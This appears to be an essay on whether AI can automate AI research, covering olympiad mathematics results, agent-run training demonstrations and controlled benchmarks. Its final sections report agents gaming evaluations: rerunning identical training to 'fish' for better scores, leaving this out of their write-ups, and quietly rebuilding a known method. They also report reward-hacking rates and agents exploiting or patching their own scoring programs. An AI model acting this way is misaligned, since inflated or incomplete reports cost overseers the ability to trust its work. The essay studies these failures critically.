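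The following July, OpenAI announced that a language model writing its proofs in ordinary English had scored 35 points. The forum thread *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* reproduces a post by Alexander Wei, a researcher at the company, describing the conditions. The model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access. Three former IMO medallists graded each proof independently and then had to agree on a score. The model produced no solution to problem 6.

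Field and colleagues call this model a version of GPT-5, but Wei's post contradicts them. He wrote that GPT-5 would come out soon, that the olympiad model was an experimental research model, and that OpenAI would not release anything with that level of mathematical ability for several months.

OpenAI chose its own graders, and its score of 35 was exactly the minimum for gold, so one lost point would have meant silver. This is less of a worry because the company published the proofs.

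Google DeepMind also scored 35, solving the same five problems within the time limit for human contestants. IMO coordinators graded its proofs by the criteria they used for the students. Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, confirmed the score and said graders found the solutions "clear, precise and most of them easy to follow". According to The Express Tribune, the organisers officially coordinated with AI developers for the first time that year.

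The official grading covered only the proofs. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* quotes Dolinar as saying that the IMO cannot validate the methods, how much computing power was used, whether people were involved or whether the results can be reproduced. A comment in *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* adds that no formal rules governed how AI systems took part. There is therefore good evidence that the five proofs are correct, but the evidence about how they were produced is much weaker.

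It is also unclear how much the 2025 result revealed about progress. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team, on a scale where easy olympiad problems score about 5 and "brutal" ones 50. The five problems the AI systems solved were rated 5 to 25. The sixth was rated 50, a rating Chen has given to only two other IMO problems since 2000. AI systems had already solved harder problems than those five. AlphaProof solved problem 6 of the 2024 IMO, rated 40, and in May 2025 Google's Deep Think solved an American olympiad problem rated 30.

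Almost nothing in the contest could have shown a new ability. A model that could solve problems rated no higher than 25 would have scored 35 points, the same as one that could solve problems rated up to 45. Problem 3, normally one of the two hardest, could be solved by trying the obvious approach. Before the contest, Epoch AI had given a 5% chance that a language model would either solve problem 3 or 6 or find a creative solution to any problem. This happened, but mostly because problem 3 was easy.

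Publicly available models came close to these results. MathArena, a project that tests models on fresh competition problems, tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 2025 olympiad. In its best of four attempts, the model solved the problem rated 25 and earned substantial partial credit on the two rated 15. For each attempt, it wrote 32 candidate solutions and judged them against one another in a knockout tournament. A professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, claimed to get the full gold-medal result from the same model by organising its work better, with no extra training. Epoch AI notes that nobody had independently verified this claim.

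Epoch AI credited the two winning models with unusual reliability. The models submitted one answer per problem, and none of the five proofs contained a logical gap.

### Perfect scores in 2026

Two Chinese companies announced perfect scores within days of the end of the 2026 olympiad in Shanghai. *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026), an AFP report in The Straits Times, says that Huawei entered a system called Celia and that Xiaohongshu, the social-media company also known as RedNote, entered dots-note-3.0. Only seven of the 666 human contestants got full marks.

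Companies received the problems after the human contestants had finished and had to submit solutions within a set time. Xiaohongshu says it allowed no human intervention and sent the solutions to the IMO organisers for grading. *AI首次拿下IMO官方满分金牌，背后藏着一套自我纠错机制* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology publication 机器之心, also describes the grading of dots-note-3.0 as official, and Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) says the same of both systems. None of these articles quotes an organiser, whereas in 2025 the IMO's president confirmed Google DeepMind's score by name. The 2026 scores are quite likely correct, but the public evidence for them comes mainly from the companies.

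Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, reported that four more models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, the start-up Axiom Math and China's Moonshot AI, scored 42. Das ran this test himself, and AI agents based on Claude graded the proofs, according to Jurnalul. An AI grader can miss the same gap an AI contestant missed, so these scores deserve less confidence than a human panel's. Still, if even two or three of them are right, perfect scores had become common among leading models a year after none had achieved one.

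A perfect score in 2026 was also more informative than 35 points in 2025, because the hard problems in 2026 seem to have been truly difficult but still solvable. For example, all six members of the British team, which finished equal eighth out of 117 countries, got full marks on problems 1 and 4. Alex Chui, who had a perfect score, also solved problems 3 and 6, but none of his teammates got more than one point on either.

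Problem 3 was a combinatorics problem about a two-player game, a type that AlphaProof had failed to solve two years earlier. Human contestants commonly turn it into a question about connected networks. According to a Chinese olympiad medallist cited by 机器之心, dots-note-3.0 instead designed a sequence of shrinking pieces of wood and proved by induction (showing that each case follows from the one before) that one player's loss could never exceed a certain limit. The proof seems to rely on a compact idea rather than a long list of cases. This is one medallist's opinion on one problem, but the team has published the proof, so others can judge it.

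The conditions were slightly different from OpenAI's in 2025, since dots-note-3.0 could use the programming language Python in its analysis. Chen (2026) reports in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that the model was also the lightest of the three in its family and still in testing. But a light model may need many attempts at a problem, so its size is not a measure of how much computing power the result took.

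### From proofs to AI research

Olympiad results matter for recursive improvement only if the methods behind them also help AI systems do AI research. The best reason to think they do is that developers stopped needing specialised systems. In 2025, language models won gold without formal languages or translators. Epoch AI had expected AlphaProof to be the likely winner, with a 70% chance of gold, and thought a language model would probably solve three problems. Wei attributed OpenAI's result to advances in general-purpose reinforcement learning and in letting a model use more computing power while it answers, and denied that the company had used a narrow, task-specific method. If he is right, the same advances should help with other long and difficult reasoning tasks, including some in AI research.

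OpenAI did not explain the method, however, and one sceptic in the forum thread doubted that the model had got this good at proofs without training on them. Google DeepMind disclosed more about its preparation. It trained its version of Gemini on additional theorem-proving data, gave it access to a collection of high-quality solutions, and added tips for olympiad problems to its instructions. This was fair, since human contestants prepare in much the same way, but it means the result came partly from effort aimed at mathematics. To get the same improvement in research skills, a company would need to make a similar effort with suitable training data.

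The models also reasoned for much longer than earlier ones. Wei ranked mathematics tests by how long a problem takes the best human solvers: six seconds for the school-level test GSM8K, one minute for the harder MATH, ten minutes for the American qualifying exam AIME, and 100 minutes for the IMO. Noam Brown, also at OpenAI, wrote in a post quoted on Simon Willison's weblog that the company's o1 model had thought for seconds, while its IMO model thought for hours. This was progress toward doing research, which requires long chains of thought in which an early mistake can ruin everything after it.

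An olympiad problem is still far from a research project. In Field's interviews, a scientist proposed a 40-hour programming task as a milestone, which is 24 times as long as Wei's 100 minutes. In July 2025 comments reproduced by Willison (2025), the mathematician Daniel Litt observed that good mathematical research takes months or years. He suspected that long-term planning, consistency, unclear rewards and other obstacles keep AI from doing it autonomously, as they do with many other jobs. Litt allowed that some of these problems might be solved soon, or might already have been.

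AI researchers are most interested in the argument about unclear rewards. Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt. Each AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a computer can check it instantly. An IMO proof runs to several pages, and Brown said that grading one takes experts hours. Training a model to write proofs in ordinary language therefore requires some automatic way to judge them.

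*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), a paper on training the Nemotron models for olympiad mathematics, gives grading instructions that require considerable judgement. A proof with one small gap that a few lines could repair gets 6 points. If the missing piece is the main difficulty of the problem, the grader must give credit only for what the solution has proved, and the score will be 4 or less, however good the rest looks. If a model can learn to apply standards like these, it might also learn to judge experimental designs or explanations of a surprising result, which have no answer key either.

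The sceptic in the forum thread objected that proofs aren't hard to check in the relevant sense. In principle, any proof can be translated into a formal language and verified by computer, so training might simply have taught the model something like an internal proof checker. Another participant replied that Brown meant only that proofs are much harder to check than numbers. Both have a point, since mathematicians may need hours to grade a proof but nearly always agree eventually. Epoch AI describes proofs as a middle case, because computers can't automatically check proofs written in ordinary language, but people have very well-developed criteria for judging them. AI researchers have no such criteria for deciding which of ten ideas deserves next month's computing time, and may disagree even after the experiment.

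Models often achieve their scores by writing many solutions, grading them and submitting the best. Scientific American compares this to several students who work separately and then hand in only their best solution. For forecasting AI research, the main problem with this technique is that it depends on recognising the good attempt. Unfairness to the human contestants matters less, since a company would happily run a thousand attempts to get one good idea. In mathematics a model can recognise a good solution by looking for errors. Some of Field's interviewees thought that AI could not yet discard bad ideas in research, and a contest in which every error is visible on the page doesn't test whether they were right.

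Xiaohongshu's model writes candidate proofs, looks for gaps, revises them and repeats the cycle, combining the best parts into a final answer. The company's team calls this "recursive self-critique" and considers it a precondition for recursive self-improvement, because a system has to find what is wrong before it can improve anything. That is plausible, but the cycle improves a proof without changing the model. Nothing in 机器之心's description of the contest suggests that the company used the corrected proofs to train a better successor.

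Contest problems also leave out much of what researchers do. The organisers choose the questions, and contestants know that each one can be answered in a few hours without advanced knowledge. An AI researcher may spend weeks on an idea without knowing whether it can work at all. Knowing that a solution exists helps considerably, because it gives a solver reason to keep going when an approach fails. Most ideas in AI also need an experiment, whereas a mathematician can work entirely on paper. Forethought's interviewees stressed experiments as a bottleneck, and better mathematical reasoning would do little to relieve it, except where it lets a researcher predict a result instead of running the test.

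Programming contests are closer than olympiad mathematics to the engineering part of AI research. In September 2025, an advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached a gold-medal standard at the finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest and solved an optimisation problem that no university team could, according to Breuer (2025) on Google's blog. However, contest programs are short, and a computer can score them by running test cases. Research engineers usually have to change a large body of existing code, and it is often unclear what a correct change would be.

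Epoch AI's *AI in math* reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led on mathematics benchmarks but not on software engineering. This suggests that mathematical ability does not carry over fully to engineering, that the two depend partly on different training, and that an olympiad score is a poor substitute for a test of engineering. A single model's ranking is weak evidence, however, and GPT-6 Astra may still be very good at engineering.

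### Harder mathematics

Once several models can get full marks, the olympiad no longer distinguishes between them, which is called saturation. Das concluded from his test that the frontier of AI had "officially moved well past IMO math". Attention has shifted to harder problems.

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's benchmark of expert-level math problems. When its hardest tier was released in July 2025, the month of the first gold-medal scores, the best result was about 5%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch AI corrected the tier between them and reduced it from 50 problems to 43, but the change is far too large for the corrections to explain. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. A benchmark of hard problems can thus stop being a useful milestone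 in little more than a year.

Benchmarks still consist of closed problems with known answers, so a group of leading mathematicians organised a test of research-level mathematics. Howlett, in *AI gets a C on its hardest math test yet*, reports that language models were useful but deeply flawed assistants in its first official round. This assessment is more cautious than the benchmark scores would suggest, perhaps because benchmarks count successes, while a research result is useful only if every part is right.

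Working mathematicians have nevertheless begun to rely on AI. According to Epoch AI, 4% of new mathematics preprints (papers posted before peer review) acknowledged using AI in April 2026, and 25% did in August. Six per cent credited AI with a substantial research contribution. Some of the increase may come from authors becoming more willing to admit using AI. The 6% is more interesting than the 25%, because an acknowledgement may cover anything from polishing the English to finding the key step.

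In July 2025, Litt asked whether an AI-generated proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon, and answered "Obviously not." The following year, an Anthropic mathematician announced that Claude had helped him prove it. The announcement casts doubt on Litt's prediction, but it is weaker evidence than a proof that other mathematicians have checked line by line, and a proof this important will need a lot of checking. Even if the proof holds up, "helped" could mean that Claude verified a few steps or that it had the central idea. Only the second would show that an AI system can supply the kind of insight that sceptics expect AI research to require.

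## Demonstrations: AI systems that train models

Several groups have published demonstrations in which an AI system "trained a model on its own" in some sense, but the phrase is vague, and people did more of the work than it suggests. These demonstrations are closer to recursive improvement than contest results are, because the AI's work produces another model or a better research agent.

### Who did which step

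Training a model and putting it to use takes seven steps: choosing the goal, getting data, writing the code, running the training and repairing it when it breaks, evaluating the result, deploying the model, and maintaining it. The table shows who did each step in three public demonstrations. Autoresearch is Karpathy's small open-source project, A-Evolve-Training comes from researchers at Amazon, and AIDE² comes from the company Weco AI.

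| Step | Autoresearch | A-Evolve-Training | AIDE² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the goal | The user | Competition organisers | Weco's researchers |
| Get data | People, in advance | People built the supply; agents added to it and changed the mix | People, in advance |
| Write the code | Karpathy wrote it; an agent edits it | People wrote it; agents edit it | People wrote the first agent; another agent rewrites it |
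| Run and repair | Agent | Agents | Agents |
| Evaluate | Agent, with a fixed test | Agents, with tests that people set up | A scoring program that people set up |
| Deploy | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| Maintain | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |

People chose the goal in each of these demonstrations. Zitong Yang, who wrote his Stanford doctoral dissertation on self-improving AI, considers this one of two reasons why self-improvement still depends on humans. The other is that AI is not yet good enough at evaluating its own results. *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* (Schlak, 2026) reports Yang's view that a truly self-learning system would need only the instruction to develop a superintelligence, and would work out the smaller tasks itself.

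Agents do best at running and repairing the training. *EvoMaster* (2026) follows one agent through 50 steps as it post-trains a Google model with 4 billion parameters to answer GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The agent's first attempt scored zero. It diagnosed the failure, changed the format of the training examples and ended with a model that scored 30%, only a little better than the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

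AI does not appear to have taken a model through all seven steps, including deployment, in any public case, but some companies are aiming for something similar. China's Z.ai plans to spend about 60% of the net proceeds from a US$5 billion fundraising round on its next models and a "fully self-training system", according to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*.

Recursive improvement doesn't require a public release, though, since a company could immediately use a new model to develop its successor. So the most important missing step is deploying the new model to take over the process that produced it.

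### Six versions of the claim

The easiest training task for an AI agent is running a known recipe. Somebody has already published the code and data, so the agent only has to start the job and keep it running. Tuning the recipe is harder, because the agent must decide what to change and tell a real gain from a lucky run. Post-training an existing model involves more decisions, such as which examples to create, whether to train by imitation or by reward, and which saved version of the model to keep. But most of the model's ability still comes from earlier training that somebody else did.

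An agent that pre-trains a model from scratch has no such head start. If it also has to invent a training method, it needs more than good engineering, because it can't follow a published recipe. The hardest task, and the only recursive one, is to produce a successor that is better at producing successors.

Post-training a large model can be a harder test than pre-training a small one. Autoresearch pre-trains models from scratch, but they are small enough that each run takes five minutes. A-Evolve-Training only post-trains, but each trial ties up expensive chips for far longer. In *A-Evolve-Training*, Shi, He and colleagues (2026) say a trial costs roughly a thousand times as much as one in small-scale work, a figure they call illustrative. An agent with five-minute runs can try almost everything and repeat whatever looks promising. At the larger scale, an agent can test only a few ideas,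 so choosing them well matters much more.

### What a 7-billion-parameter run takes

One of Field's interviewees proposed as a milestone that an AI system train a model with 7 billion parameters, almost without human help. A standard approximation gives the amount of computation this would take:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, training uses about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct the model.

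A common rule of thumb for making the most of a fixed amount of computation is to train on 20 tokens per parameter, which is 140 billion tokens for a model with 7 billion parameters. This training takes about 5.9 × 10²¹ operations. A modern AI chip (a GPU) that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would need about 4,100 hours, so 64 such chips would finish in under three days.

Developers often train small models on far more data, because a small model is cheap to run and the extra training makes it more capable. Training the same model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 107 times as much computation, or about 440,000 GPU-hours. The 64 chips would need more than nine months. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, the cost rises from about $8,000 to $875,000.

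The milestone as worded covers both runs because it doesn't specify the amount of data. It also doesn't specify how good the finished model must be, so an agent could pass by downloading a published recipe, running it and producing a poor model. To rule this out, the milestone would have to state the data, the code the agent starts with and the score the model must reach on a test the agent has never seen. It would also need a rule for counting human interventions, because "almost without human help" could describe a run in which someone restarted one job or a run in which someone chose every important setting.

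An evaluator could let an agent try the cheaper version ten times for about $80,000 and report how often it succeeded. Ten tries at the larger version would cost nearly $9 million.

### Tuning a small model overnight

Autoresearch has three files that matter, according to the website Garry's List. One is fixed, one contains the code that trains a small language model, and one is a plain-text file in which a person tells an AI agent how to approach the research. The agent tries one change to the training code at a time. Each run takes exactly five minutes on one GPU, which allows about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 in a night.

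At the chip speed assumed above, each of these runs uses about 1/49,000 as much computation as the smaller 7-billion-parameter run. Because the runs are so small, anyone with a suitable chip can test the claim at home. But a change that helps in a five-minute run may not help in one that lasts weeks.

*Karpathy's Autoresearch* (Bansal, 2026) reports that AI agents made 110 changes in 12 hours to nanochat, the larger Karpathy project from which autoresearch derives. The changes reduced the validation loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it did not train on, without slowing training. Nanochat's training time had also fallen from three hours to two within a month, but that reduction reflects all the work on the project, including better data, so it doesn't measure the agents' contribution.

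Validation loss can overstate an agent's progress if the agent also uses it to choose which changes to keep. After a hundred comparisons on the same text, some of the changes it kept will probably suit that text by chance. Testing the final model once on a separate set of text would show how much of the gain holds beyond the validation text.

Autoresearch isn't recursive, because the small model it trains is never used as the researcher. The researcher is always a general-purpose coding agent that the user picks. According to Fortune (2026), Karpathy wants many agents to explore different changes in parallel, "to emulate a research community" of PhD students.

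Karpathy also wrote that a swarm of agents could work this way on any metric that takes fairly little compute to evaluate, or that has a proxy that takes less, such as the performance of a smaller network. This would cover a lot of AI research. It would work less well where a better proxy score doesn't mean a better result on the real goal, as happened with A-Evolve-Training.

### Post-training a 30-billion-parameter model

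Shi and colleagues' system entered the NVIDIA Nemotron-Reasoning Challenge, a public competition to make a given model better at logic puzzles. The solver has to find a hidden rule, such as one that turns one string of bits into another. Over several weeks, AI agents post-trained a 30-billion-parameter model on clusters of NVIDIA H200 chips.

The agents worked in four rounds, with eight agents in each. In each round, one agent reran the starting recipe to show how much scores varied by chance, and the other seven each explored a different kind of change. They edited the code and data, launched jobs, fixed failures and tested the results. Another agent then summarised the round, and a different one used the summary to write the search policy for the next round.

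| Round | Internal test | Public leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The best human entry scored 0.87, so the system closed six of the seven points between its starting recipe and the leader. On 1 June 2026 it ranked 8th among roughly 4,000 entries, which is impressive given that nobody intervened between setting up the code and submitting the result.

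In the third round, the agents raised the internal score a lot, mostly by fitting one type of puzzle where performance had looked weak, but the leaderboard score barely moved. The system then changed its policy and asked the next agents for changes that might lower the internal score while raising the leaderboard score. Shi and colleagues consider this a discovery because the system changed what it counted as evidence.

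That seems to me a little generous, because people had already written fixed instructions telling the policy-writing agent to treat the leaderboard as authoritative, watch the gap between the two scores, and try other kinds of change when the leaderboard score stalled. The agents did not have to discover that an internal test can mislead, though they still had to work out which puzzles were misleading them and what to do about it.

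People also supplied a tested package of model, data pipeline, training code and evaluation code, which every agent had to start from. They designed the organisation of agents too. Their first design divided the work among separate data, training and evaluation agents, like a human team, but it failed because errors built up as the agents handed work to one another. The claim that no human was in the loop is therefore accurate for the final campaign, but it leaves out the human research that made the campaign work.

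The test was not fully independent either, because the system fetched the leaderboard after every round and used it to decide what to try next. Shi and colleagues call the leaderboard score "held-out", but that term usually means that the test data played no part in development. Some of the final point or two could therefore come from adapting to the leaderboard. A score on fresh puzzles would settle this, as would a second campaign. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they ran only one campaign on one benchmark.

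They also ran the system on models with 120 billion and 550 billion parameters. They had no human result for comparison, so they claim only that the process runs at that scale, not that the resulting models are good.

The campaign did not test whether the system became better at making improvements. The 30-billion-parameter model learned to solve puzzles but never joined the agents that were training it. Each round also started from the original package rather than the previous winner. The search policy did carry over, with the settings that had worked and a list of failed approaches, so later agents had better instructions than earlier ones. It is unclear whether this made them better researchers or only kept them from repeating mistakes on this one task.

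### Rewriting the research agent

AIDE², which Weco's researchers describe in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, changes the agent that does the research. The underlying language models stay fixed, and an AI system rewrites the code around them that controls how the agent searches for solutions, what it remembers and how it checks its work.

In the inner loop, a research agent works on a set of tasks, such as training a model to a target or speeding up an algorithm, with a fixed dollar budget for each. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the first one's code. The rewritten agent attempts the tasks, a program scores its solutions on data the agent couldn't see, and the system keeps the rewrite only if the average score beats the best so far. The inner agent used Gemini 3 Flash, a cheap model, and the outer one used Claude Opus 4.7.

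In eight days without human intervention, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites. The system kept seven, and the score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own production agent, which people had developed over two years, scored 0.749.

Keeping seven rewrites is weaker evidence of improvement than it sounds. In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) calculate how many changes such a loop would keep if every change were useless and the scores differed only by luck. The second score has a one-in-two chance of being the best so far, the third one in three, and so on, which adds up to an average of 4.2 "improvements" over 99 proposals. By the same reasoning, a loop making only useless changes would keep seven or more in roughly one run in nine. Weco ran the whole procedure twice more, and those runs kept two and four rewrites.

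This calculation assumes that the luck in each score is independent, which isn't quite true when every agent attempts the same tasks. But it shows why tests that weren't used to choose the rewrites give better evidence. Weco used four such benchmarks, and the final agent matched or beat the production agent on all of them. One was on weather forecasting, a subject that never came up during the run. On that benchmark, the improved agents found nearly the same solution in each of three attempts, while the starting agent and the production agent each came close to it at most once.

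Much of the gain seems to come from managing prompts and effort better. The starting agent put its whole history into every prompt, so its prompts kept growing. The final agent uses short summaries, and its typical prompts were about 50 times shorter on two of the benchmarks, which allows more attempts within a fixed budget. It also switches strategy at regular intervals, so it doesn't spend the whole run refining one idea.

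Weco also tested for reward hacking, which means raising a score without achieving what the score is supposed to measure. On 38 test cases that involved writing code for graphics chips, the rate was 55% for the starting agent, 32% for the final agent, and 39% for the production agent. The drop from the starting agent is encouraging, but the final and production agents differ by only three cases.

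### Whether the improver improved

In AIDE²'s main run, the production agent wrote all 99 rewrites of a separate agent. To find out whether an improved agent would do this job better, Weco ran what it calls an ignition test. The production agent and an agent from halfway through the run each made three attempts to improve the same starting agent, with 50 steps per attempt.

The improved agent's final score averaged 0.780, and the production agent's averaged 0.782. The improved agent seemed to get near its final score sooner, after about 20 steps instead of 40, but the results varied so much between attempts that Weco calls the test inconclusive. More attempts would have been too expensive.

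Both agents need the same starting point, because a large gain on a weak system doesn't necessarily take more skill than a small gain on a strong one. In a self-improving system, the improver and the system it improves change together, so a record of progress can't show which of them caused the gains. Gains might grow because the next improvements are easier to find, even if the improver is no better than before. They might also shrink while the improver gets better, because the remaining improvements are harder.

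Chen and colleagues use the term "swap test" for comparing an earlier and a later improver from the same starting point. They looked for swap tests in 114 studies of self-improving systems, found by searching papers posted up to October 2026. Of the 90 studies that described their own system as recursive self-improvement, 26 claimed that the improvement procedure itself had got better. Only four of those 26 ran a swap test that gave both improvers the same budget.

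Many studies also skipped simpler precautions. Of the 90 studies, 22% reran the whole process at least twice and tested the results properly, and 60% evaluated the finished system on tasks that had not been used to choose it. An AI assistant did most of the classification behind these figures, and Chen and colleagues found many mistakes when they checked its work against a human reader's. In the random sample that a person read, the shares were lower, at 14% and 45%.

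### Five levels of control

In September 2026, 35 researchers in China proposed a scale for self-improving AI in *The Last AI Built by Humans*. They came from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, among others. The paper has not gone through peer review, according to Live Science. The scale has five levels, which The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) summarises along these lines:

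| Level | What the AI decides |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing important; it carries out upgrades that people designed |
| 2 | Where it is weak, and how to fix it |
| 3 | What it should learn next |
| 4 | How to adapt once it is in use |
| 5 | How the improvement process itself should work |

The paper classifies 491 existing papers by how much of the improvement process an AI system controls. It puts about three-quarters at Levels 1 and 2, and 5.9%, or around 29 papers, at Level 5. A system can reach Level 5 by redesigning its own improvement process even if the redesign makes that process worse, so the paper can place work at this level and still describe sustained gains across generations of models as an open problem.

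Even at Level 5, people may still set the objectives, protect the tests, grant computing power and veto releases. The level also depends on the field, because software gives quicker feedback than robots do. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a paper on robot skills, places its own system at the first three levels and does not claim Level 5.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) uses a different, four-level scale that grades evidence and treats autonomy separately. At L0 a system adapts only within the current task, and at L1 it keeps the gain for later tasks. L2 requires the system to revise part of its improvement process and pass the revision on. L3 requires a controlled test in which the revised improver does better. A-Evolve-Training arguably reaches L2, because its agents rewrote the search policy that governed later rounds. AIDE²'s ignition test was an inconclusive attempt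 to show L3.

The scale of evidence is more useful for tracking recursive improvement because its top level measures whether improvement is getting better. The five-level scale is more useful for identifying who would notice if something went wrong.

### What one success proves

How much an existence proof shows depends partly on how many attempts came before it. If an agent succeeds 5% of the time, a team that tries 50 times has a 92% chance of at least one success to publish. The post-training example in *EvoMaster* is one of two runs chosen because they showed the feedback process clearly. Choosing runs this way is reasonable for explaining a system, but it gives little evidence of how often the system works. Scored benchmarks of model training, which set many agents the same task, give better evidence of that.

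Human help is also easy to miss, because much of it happens before the reported run begins. Readers know about the failed first design of A-Evolve-Training only because Shi and colleagues chose to report it. Other teams may have rewritten their instructions many times before the run they describe as autonomous. A log of every change that people made, including changes between failed runs, would be more convincing than a statement that nobody intervened.

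A system may also appear to succeed by exploiting its evaluator. Chen and colleagues describe a study in which a model's own judge accepted more and more of its answers while their true accuracy stayed the same. In a robotics study, changes to a robot's skills kept passing their tests, but the robot never completed the task. Hidden test data doesn't fully solve this problem if the final judge has the same weaknesses as the one used during development. For example, two AI judges might both give higher scores to long answers.

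A milder case occurred with AIDE². One task's scoring program crashed whenever a single test failed, and the final agent's code includes a patch that prevents this. Weco points out that the system repaired the fault instead of exploiting it. This is reassuring about this agent, but an agent that can patch its own scoring program could in principle also exploit it.

The objection I find hardest to answer from the public record is that frontier models are much larger than the ones in these demonstrations. The companies that could repeat the experiments at full size have reasons not to publish. Even a perfect result on a small model would not show whether the agent could succeed with only a few very expensive trials.

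Defenders of existence proofs can reply that a rare success is still an early sign. Many people doubt that AI can do a given piece of research at all, and one well-documented success shows that it can, however many failures came first. Reliability can then improve quickly. At the mathematical olympiad, AI systems went from silver to reported perfect scores in two years. Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, compares self-improving AI with image generation around 2016, when the pictures were poor but only a few years from being very good. He told Schlak that he sees a 10% chance of self-improving AI within two years and a 50% chance within five. Clune is an expert, but he also has an interest in being optimistic, because he co-founded a company that has raised more than $650 million to build self-improving AI.

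As with olympiad proofs, a low success rate matters little if the company can recognise the good attempt, so the evaluator's quality is decisive. AIDE²'s scores were noisy, and Weco's researchers warn that one falsely accepted rewrite can derail everything that follows. Chen and colleagues cite experiments in which a stricter rule that accounts for repeated testing cut the share of false promotions from as much as 20.7% to zero.

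Existence proofs are also easy for outsiders to understand, and they are more useful as warnings if someone repeats the test later. An independent group could give each new generation of agents the 140-billion-token task, with the same starting code, a hidden test and ten attempts. A rise from one success in ten to eight in ten would show much more than the first success did.

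## Controlled tests of AI research ability

When an agent trains a model successfully once, it may have been lucky, or its team may have given it help that nobody recorded. Controlled tests reduce both problems. Testers give every agent the same task, starting code, time and computing power, and run each agent several times to see how much its results vary by chance. Ideally, skilled people also do the same task, because a score means little without a human baseline.

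Few tests meet all of these conditions. In a proposal for a new measure, METR (2026) observes that most benchmarks of AI research have no good human baseline. Skilled researchers are expensive, and a task that takes an agent one night may take a person a week.

### Three early benchmarks

MLE-bench, which OpenAI released in October 2024, uses 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model for a given dataset. An agent has to prepare the data, train a model and submit predictions. It passes if its score would have earned a medal. OpenAI's o1 passed 16.9% of the competitions at launch, and a system using Google's Gemini 3 passed 64.4% in February 2026, according to *AI R&D Automation*, a web page that summarises other people's results. Large numbers of people entered the competitions, so their scores provide a human baseline. But many entrants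 published their solutions, which models may have read in training.

METR's RE-Bench, from November 2024, compares AI agents with human experts on seven research engineering tasks, such as speeding up a program for graphics chips. With two hours, the best agents outscored the experts, but the experts gained more from extra time. When both had 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, the experts scored about twice as high as the best agent. The agents could write and test solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts, and one wrote a faster chip program than any expert did. The agents of 2024 were therefore better at trying things quickly than at building on what they had tried.

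In PaperBench, which OpenAI released in April 2025, an agent has to reproduce the results of a research paper from its text, without the original code. The test covers 20 papers from a 2024 conference, according to Scale AI's *OpenAI's PaperBench*. The papers' authors helped write the grading guides, which list 8,316 separate outcomes, so an agent can earn credit for correct code even if its final numbers don't match. Because the agent already knows from the paper which idea works, PaperBench tests the ability to carry out research much more than the ability to devise it.

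### Rediscovering a training method

In October 2026, Epoch AI published early results from InnovationEval, a test that covers the whole research process, from having an idea to showing that it works. Epoch AI picked a recent paper that the models had not seen in training and asked agents to find an improvement as large as the paper's (David Owen and Lynette Bye, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, 2026).

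The paper introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a post-training method in which a model receives both a score for each attempt and feedback on what went wrong. The model then trains itself to answer as it would after seeing that feedback.

Two models took the test, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours, worth $6,000 at a price of $2 per hour, and no internet access. Each had to beat a strong existing method. Epoch AI compared the agents' gains with SDPO's, which amounts to this calculation:

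share of the human gain = (agent's score − baseline score) ÷ (SDPO's score − baseline score)

Fable 5 made no real gain. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but its method made training much slower. After similar amounts of training time, the legitimate part of Sol's method achieved 15% of SDPO's gain. Even that seems to have come from copying methods Sol already knew.

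The legitimate part excludes a trick that both agents used. When they struggled to make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives even a useless method more chances at a good score. If a method's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average, even when the method does nothing. Both agents recognised in their transcripts that this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model).

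Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them. Both write-ups described the agents' mechanisms in detail but did not disclose that these had little effect. They also barely mentioned the earlier work they drew on. Owen and Bye can't tell how much of this was intentional cheating and how much was confusion. Either way, a person has to check everything the agents claim, which uses up some of the time automation was supposed to save.

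Newer models came out before Epoch AI had finished its write-up. Because they had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, Epoch AI could no longer use them to test innovation, but it could test whether knowing the paper's answer was enough to match its result. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without saying so. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several bad results. In a separate run, Epoch AI gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original result.

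This complicates the view of researchers who were interviewed, who tended to expect that AI would find it easier to carry out research than to devise it. An agent that knows the right idea and still can't make it work is struggling with execution. But agents that had to find their own idea did worse than Astra, so ideas seem to be a bottleneck too.

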